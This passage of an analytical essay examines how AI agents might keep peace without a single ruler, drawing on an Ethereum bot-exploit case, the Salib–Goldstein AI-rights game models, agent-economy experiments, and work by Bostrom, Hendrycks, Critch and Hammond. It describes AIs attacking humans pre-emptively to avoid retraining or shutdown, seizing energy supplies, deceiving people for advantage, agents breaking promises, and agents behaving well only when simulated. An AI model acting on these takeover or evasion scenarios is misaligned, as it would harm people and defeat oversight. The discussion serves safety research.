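2. A validator normally has to commit itself to a block before it can see the contents, because otherwise it could exploit the trades inside. The brothers' validator signed a commitment with two false entries that made the block invalid. The relay, the intermediary holding the contents, did not check those entries and released them.
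3. The brothers then built a different block. It kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait orders with sales of the tokens that the bots were buying.

The bots ended up with almost worthless tokens. The network automatically fined the validator for signing two blocks, but only by about one ether, then worth roughly $2,000. The promise not to exploit the bots' trades had depended on a software check that failed, and the fine was far too small to enforce the promise instead.

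A jury could not agree on a verdict in November 2025. Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers on 16 November 2026 (The Jerusalem Post, *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*). Fraud requires a false statement that matters to the person deceived, and Clarke ruled that prosecutors had not shown one. The bait orders contained no promise to the bots, and the false entries did not influence the relay because it never checked them. According to Protos, Clarke described Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". UA.News reports that the decision also provides for closing the case.

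The ruling makes it harder to argue that the state keeps order among these bots, and for now their owners have more reason to rely on better software than on fraud law. But it is only one decision about particular charges, and Clarke did not decide whether the brothers had broken other laws. The brothers also spent two and a half years under indictment, which may discourage others.

### How much the bots decide

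Most of these bots are simple programs. Flashbots describes one that sends a transaction, checks prices on many exchanges, trades if there is a profit, and otherwise stops. The competition is therefore between the bots' owners, as Lee and colleagues noted of trading programs. The gradual move towards smaller raises may reflect programmers learning from one another's bots.

It is hard to tell how many AI agents have joined these bots. Wu and Öz could classify thousands of bots by how they searched for trades, but transaction records don't show whether a person or an AI model chose the strategy. Language models seem better suited to writing and revising bots than to placing individual bids, since a bot may have to respond to a rival within a fraction of a second. If many owners asked the same few models for a strategy, their bots might chase the same opportunities at the same time, like the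 agents that all chose the same server.

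## Proposals for peace among AI systems without a single ruler

If a trading bot breaks the law, a court can summon its owner. More advanced AI systems might hold resources themselves, pursue goals that no person chose, and be strong enough to defy a court. Some writers think law and trade could still keep the peace with such systems. Others propose specially designed markets, or agents that can check one another's promises. Pessimists expect competition to do great harm unless someone has the power to stop it.

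### Law instead of shared values

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people worry too much about whether future AI systems will share their values. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson argues that our distant ancestors could keep the peace only with people they knew, and so learned to fear strangers. Humans have since developed trade, contracts, law and treaties, which work between very different people. AI systems would only have to be similar enough to us to use these methods. Hanson compares living among far more capable AI systems to retiring abroad. A retiree with few skills to sell doesn't need to share the locals' tastes, but does need them to respect property.

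The argument depends on AI systems using the same law among themselves as with people. An AI that helped to seize human savings would then weaken the rule that protects its own savings. Similarly, small agents in the pillage game defend each other because each expects to be the next victim. But if the AI systems could agree that only humans may be robbed, none of them would expect to be next.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites a case of such selective robbery. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the assets of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Lenders could not recover money from merchants in prison, so foreigners became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant. The seizures harmed many people who were not targets, as Hanson's argument would predict. This did not stop the Inquisition, which used the proceeds to find more victims.

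*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, objects that people would be far better off with an AI that wanted them to do well than with one that only traded with them. That seems right, but law would still matter if nobody knew how to build the first kind. Hanson's argument leaves open who would enforce the law. A state could do it, or the AI systems could punish offenders together, but either would have to be able to punish the strongest AI system.

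### How trade could prevent an attack

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, propose that AI systems should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations do. They focus mainly on AI systems of "moderate power", which might escape human control but would run a serious risk in a fight with humanity.

Under present law, an AI system is property. If its goals differ from its owner's, the owner has a reason to retrain it or shut it down. An AI that expects this has a reason to attack first, and to disempower the police and the army too, because they would side with the owner. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma between AIs and humans. The table gives the AIs' payoff first.

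| | Humans hold back | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| AIs hold back | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| AIs attack | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

Threatening the AIs with punishment changes nothing, because they already expect to be shut down. A law against deleting them might help. Suppose that under this law owners can still make AIs work for them, but an AI that obeys gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AIs prefer 1,500 to the 1,000 they would get from a war, and humans prefer 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone.

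However, this peace depends heavily on the payoffs. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, which would leave them with less than 3,000. The AIs would also have reason to doubt that the protection would last, since every improvement in their position comes at the humans' expense.

Without enforceable contracts, a sale is a small prisoner's dilemma, because the buyer gains by not paying and the seller by not delivering. If a court makes cheating unprofitable, both sides keep the deal, and in the model each earns 3. A court could not enforce a treaty against all-out war, because the winner could abolish the court, but it can enforce a series of small contracts, such as one to exchange computing time for a vaccine. After 1,667 such deals, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than it would have gained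 by attacking.

Peace is still not certain, because attacking remains the best response to an attack. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which both cooperation and conflict are equilibria and much depends on what each side expects. If long-run trade is worth 6,000 to each side, trading is better than attacking when the chance that the other side attacks is below one half. If trade is worth only 5,100, that threshold falls to one in eleven. If it is worth 50,000, trading is better unless an attack is almost certain.

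Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting the rights early, while AI systems are still weak. At that stage humans could take everything the systems produce, so choosing to share would be a convincing sign that humans meant to cooperate.

### Two assumptions about the future

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the lower weight that agents give to later rewards, and say that including it would in general only increase the number of deals required. That is true only if the discount is very small. Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance after each deal that trade ends for an unrelated reason. Each side can then expect to earn 3/0.001 = 3,000 from trade, which is less than the 5,000 from an attack, however long the game could last. Trade is worth more than an attack only if the chance is below 0.06 per cent. The payoffs are only illustrative, but with any payoffs, peace fails if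 an attack is worth too much compared with a single deal.

The model also assumes that an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned. In a smaller example in the article's appendix, each round of trade is worth 4 to each side, and a successful attack leaves the attacker with 10 in total. Three rounds of trade bring in 12, so trading is better than attacking. But if an attacker could keep the 8 it had earned in the first two rounds and add 10 by attacking in the third, it would have 18. If both sides also knew which round was the last, cooperation would break down from the end backwards, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that cooperation would then require a game without a known end.

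### When AI systems no longer need people

If people had nothing left to offer, future trade would be worth nothing and the original prisoner's dilemma would return. Salib and Goldstein think people could have something to offer for a long time because of comparative advantage. Their example is an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible and is better than people at everything, including maintaining its own servers. Suppose a maintenance job would use computing time worth 100 to the AI, and a person will do it in exchange for something the AI can produce with resources worth 5. The AI gains 95 by hiring the person, no matter how much better it would have done the job.

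This depends on which resource limits the AI. People don't need advanced chips to live, so an AI short of chips can leave them alone. But people need energy. Suppose energy limits the AI, and the worker's share could power computation worth 200. If the AI takes this energy and maintains the servers itself, it gains 100 overall, whereas it loses 5 if it hires the worker. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve.

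Comparative advantage shows that trade is better than no interaction, but not that it is better than robbery. Once AI systems could gain more by taking human resources than by trading, only the damage from a war would deter them. Salib and Goldstein suggest preserving this deterrent with an off switch that works at least some of the time, or with a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs tried to take over.

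The proposed rights could bring this point closer, because an AI could spend its earnings on becoming more powerful. Salib and Goldstein concede that rights would increase the danger if an AI of moderate power used them to become so strong that it neither feared people nor gained from trading with them. This seems plausible, since money buys computing time. The possibility also creates a commitment problem, because AIs that expect to become stronger cannot credibly promise to keep trading.

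Salib and Goldstein's remedy is to attach duties to the rights. AI systems could not invest in weapons, could improve themselves only under human oversight, and would have to record how they used their computing time. Penalties would depend on how far a violation helped an AI to escape control, even if no harm had yet occurred. They also oppose giving AIs a general right to privacy or a right to copy themselves freely.

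Human courts and regulators would enforce all of this, so the proposal relies on a central authority, at least until AI systems can defy it. The proposal also barely addresses peace among the AI systems, because Salib and Goldstein model them as a single player. They defend this by pointing out that copies of one system with identical goals might act as one. This defense does not cover agents that work for ten different owners, because they would not act as one.

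### Markets with equal budgets

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, expect AI agents to trade with one another faster than people can supervise. They want people to design these markets before they emerge by accident. They are especially concerned that trouble could easily spread to the human economy. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading set off a sudden collapse in share prices. A separate currency for AI agents might help to contain a similar crisis.

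To divide scarce resources such as computing power or access to data, the designers could give every user the same amount of this currency and let the users' agents bid in an auction. The idea comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. It aims to pass what he called the envy test, which requires that nobody prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own.

Suppose 50 of the cluster's 100 hours are during the day and 50 are at night, and each of the ten agents has 100 credits. Eight agents value a daytime hour twice as much as a night-time hour, and two value both equally. The prices settle at 13.3 credits for a daytime hour and 6.7 for a night-time hour. The two flexible agents buy 15 night-time hours each. Each of the other eight gets 7.5 daytime hours, or a mix it values equally, so no agent prefers another's hours to its own. Giving every agent five daytime and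 five night-time hours would have been worth the same to the eight agents but a third less to the other two.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that, even with equal budgets, more capable agents may bid more cleverly or get more out of what they buy, and they cite evidence that better AI assistants negotiate better deals. An owner might also obtain extra budgets by inventing users. To prevent this, the researchers suggest requiring proof that each account belongs to a different person, such as an iris scan.

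Unequal power is a more serious problem for peace. In the bargaining models, an agent that expects more from a fight than it has now will demand a transfer, even if the current division is fair. The outcome of an auction with equal budgets does not depend on who would win a fight, so someone must stop the strongest agents from taking what the others have bought.

Tomašev and colleagues would divide this job among several enforcers. AI overseers would watch transactions and enforce basic rules, automated judges could freeze accounts, and people would review the hardest cases. Regulators could withdraw an agent's credentials or make it illegal to deal with unregistered agents. The market would be decentralised in that no one sets the prices, but a central authority would enforce its rules.

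### Exchange with few outside rules

Simulated markets usually assign agents to be buyers or sellers, but *AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) gave agents scarce work and a way to make payments, without assigning roles or strategies. The study ran 24 small worlds for up to 25 days, each with six agents based on GPT or DeepSeek models. Each agent started with 38 units of energy, used three units a day plus 0.08 for each call to its model, and shut down at zero. Agents assigned to one of the three daily computer-security puzzles earned 14, 22 or 34 units for solving it, depending on the puzzle. Agents could also talk, hold elections and give each other energy.

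In the 12 main worlds, the agents made 86 transfers. Of these, 34 went to agents that could not have paid the next day's charge, and 30 of those recipients were still active after it. Agents also lent energy and traded votes for access to work, although nobody had told them to. In an earlier world with no paid work, agents sent 83 messages but never transferred anything.

Zhang and Shang take this as a sign that exchange needs productive work to start. The evidence is weak, because they ran only one world without work, and two of the 12 worlds with work also had no transfers.

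Nothing enforced the agents' promises. One candidate promised a voter a puzzle, won the election, gave the puzzles to others and later admitted to breaking the promise. Across the 24 worlds, agents made 54 promises of access to work and kept 15. Zhang and Shang classed only two of the rest as clear breaches, because they treated a promise as broken only if its maker had won and could have kept it. They also recorded 20 loans, but they counted a loan only if a transfer back followed within a day, so the total excludes any that were never repaid.

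Zhang and Shang also tested the effect of real authority. In half of the main worlds, the elected leader decided who got the puzzles, while in the other half the leader had only a title and the software assigned the puzzles at random. Leaders with real power often chose themselves, and inequality in their worlds was 0.085 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Almost all of the increase came from differences in energy, not in how many puzzles each agent got. But these worlds averaged 2.7 fewer days on which work went unassigned, and the longest time any agent went without work was 1.5 days shorter.

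Competition also continued when survival was not at stake. In four worlds where running out of energy had no consequences, agents made only one transfer, compared with 41 in the matching worlds. They still contested 89 elections for control over the puzzles.

The experiment shows that agents can begin to exchange without a court, but it doesn't test whether they would keep the peace, because the software protected every balance and the agents had no way to steal. Exchange also did not sustain the agents for long. In the main worlds they lasted 11 days on average, and together they spent about 1,470 units on calls to their models while earning only 944 from work.

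### The case against unregulated competition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that competition could destroy much of what people value even without a war. Agents that spend part of their wealth on things they enjoy will grow more slowly than agents that put everything into growth. Suppose two agents start with equal wealth, and one grows by 10 per cent a year while the other spends more on enjoyment and grows by 9 per cent. The first will be 2.5 times as rich as the second after 100 years and 96 times as rich after 500. No single agent can stop this by restraining itself. Bostrom concluded that preventing this outcome might require a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level.

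One reply is that an agent can be outgrown without being robbed. The slower agent in the example becomes far richer than it was, and it can go on enjoying life if its property is secure. Hanson's comparison with retirement relies on this. But in the pillage game and in many contests, wealth also makes an agent stronger, so one that falls behind eventually can no longer defend what it has. Whether Bostrom or Hanson is right therefore depends largely on whether the law can protect the weak when the gap in wealth becomes enormous.

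Bostrom's idea could also be compatible with decentralised peace. In his account, a singleton could be a world government, a dominant AI, or a set of norms that includes effective provisions for its own enforcement. If the agents enforced such norms themselves, they would have no ruler above them. The main danger of a singleton, as Bostrom acknowledges, is that if it goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it, since no rival would be left to resist it.

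In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued that competition between companies and between armies would favour AI systems that gain influence and deceive people when it benefits them, even if nobody set out to build such systems. He reasoned that natural selection needs variation, some way of passing on traits, and differences in success, and that AI systems meet all three conditions because developers build many versions, copy the successful ones and drop the rest.

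But selection favours whatever the environment rewards, which is not always aggression. In the experiment where agents paid for every token, the frugal ones survived without attacking anyone. In the simulation of players who copied their more successful neighbours, everyone ended up cooperating when the stakes and the temptation to defect were low. Hendrycks also proposed ways to change the outcome, including designing AI systems' motives carefully, limiting what the systems can do, and creating institutions that encourage cooperation. Developers could do the first two, but a developer under pressure from rivals may need a regulator to make everyone else do the same.

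The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a different danger in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In his scenario, companies hand more and more of their management to AI systems because those that do so outcompete the rest. These companies come to trade mostly with one another, and people gradually lose the ability to understand or redirect them. Eventually industry overuses shared resources that people need and machines do not, such as drinking water and breathable air, until they run out. No company wants this, but stopping one would achieve little because another would take its place.

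If each company's AI really served its human owners, it could warn them and help them agree on limits, since the owners need air too. But *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI agents that faithfully serve different people can still come into conflict if those people's interests diverge. The whaling countries knew that whale populations were declining and still failed to keep to sustainable quotas. Something probably has to make restraint benefit every company at once, as Base's operator did for the bots by charging a minimum fee.

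### What can go wrong between AI agents

Hammond and colleagues wrote their survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems. They define conflict as a failure to cooperate between agents with different goals, so it includes overuse of shared resources as well as fighting. They distinguish it from miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to work together, and from collusion, in which agents cooperate when they should be competing. Peace among agents can therefore harm others, as when bidders in an auction agree to keep prices low at the sellers' expense.

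The survey names seven risk factors. Six of them bear directly on disputes over resources:

| Risk factor | What it could mean for a shared resource |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | An agent demands too much because it does not know what the other will accept |
| Commitment and trust | Agents reject a good bargain because neither believes the other will keep it |
| Network effects | Agents built on the same model all crowd the same server |
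| Selection pressures | Owners keep the agents that take the most |
| Destabilising dynamics | Each agent's reaction provokes a stronger one |
| Multi-agent security | An outsider tricks agents into handing over what they hold |

Hammond and colleagues also point out that developers test AI systems mostly in isolation, although the systems will soon interact. Such tests can be misleading, since capable models in the mixed fishery groups often failed to preserve the lake's fish stock when another model overfished.

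### Agents that can inspect one another

Software agents may have a way to make binding promises that people lack. Hammond and colleagues list mutual simulation and transparency among the possible remedies for commitment problems. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz set out the basic idea in 2004. Return to the two agents that each have ten hours and can raid each other. Each owner now submits a program that can read the other program before it acts:

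*If the other program is identical to this one, hold back. Otherwise, raid.*

If both owners submit this program, each agent keeps its ten hours. An owner who submits anything else faces a raid and ends up with at most eight. Neither owner gains by switching, even if the agents meet only once and there is no court.

The rule is brittle because a harmless difference in the code would start a fight. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld, a contributor to the survey, proposed a more forgiving version. In a small fraction of cases, say 5 per cent, the agent holds back without checking. Otherwise it simulates how the other agent would act towards it and copies that action. When two such agents meet, each simulation contains another simulation, but after an average of 20 levels a simulated agent holds back without checking. Every level above copies that choice, so both agents hold back. An agent that always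 raids them gets 12 hours in 5 per cent of cases and 8 hours in the rest. Its average of 8.2 hours is less than the 10 it would get by cooperating.

These methods are harder to apply to language models. Reading the billions of numbers inside a model does not reliably reveal how it will behave. Simulating the model is more practical, but an agent that can tell a simulation from the real situation could behave well only in the simulation. An agent's owner could also replace it after the inspection, so other agents need some guarantee that the program they inspected is the one that will act. The sandwich bots on Ethereum relied on a similar software check, which failed.

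Openness can also help an attacker, as it did when Bhandary and colleagues let agents see their neighbours' forces. Cryptography might let agents reveal less. Tomašev and colleagues describe zero-knowledge proofs, which let an agent prove one fact, such as its ability to afford a purchase, without revealing its whole budget. An agent might similarly prove that its program forbids raids without showing what it is guarding.

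The ability to make binding commitments also makes threats more credible. Suppose A's program raids unless B hands over 1.5 hours. B keeps 8.5 hours if it complies and gets eight if it refuses and raids back, so it complies. If B's program is already committed to refusing all such demands, both agents raid and end up with eight hours each. Hammond and colleagues list extortion and mistaken commitments among the risks, and suggest limiting agents' power to commit themselves and keeping humans involved.

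Mutual inspection is the closest of these proposals to peace without a ruler, because the programs themselves enforce the peace. But whoever controls the machines could change a program or stop it from running. The ten agents would need a cluster on which none of their owners could do that.
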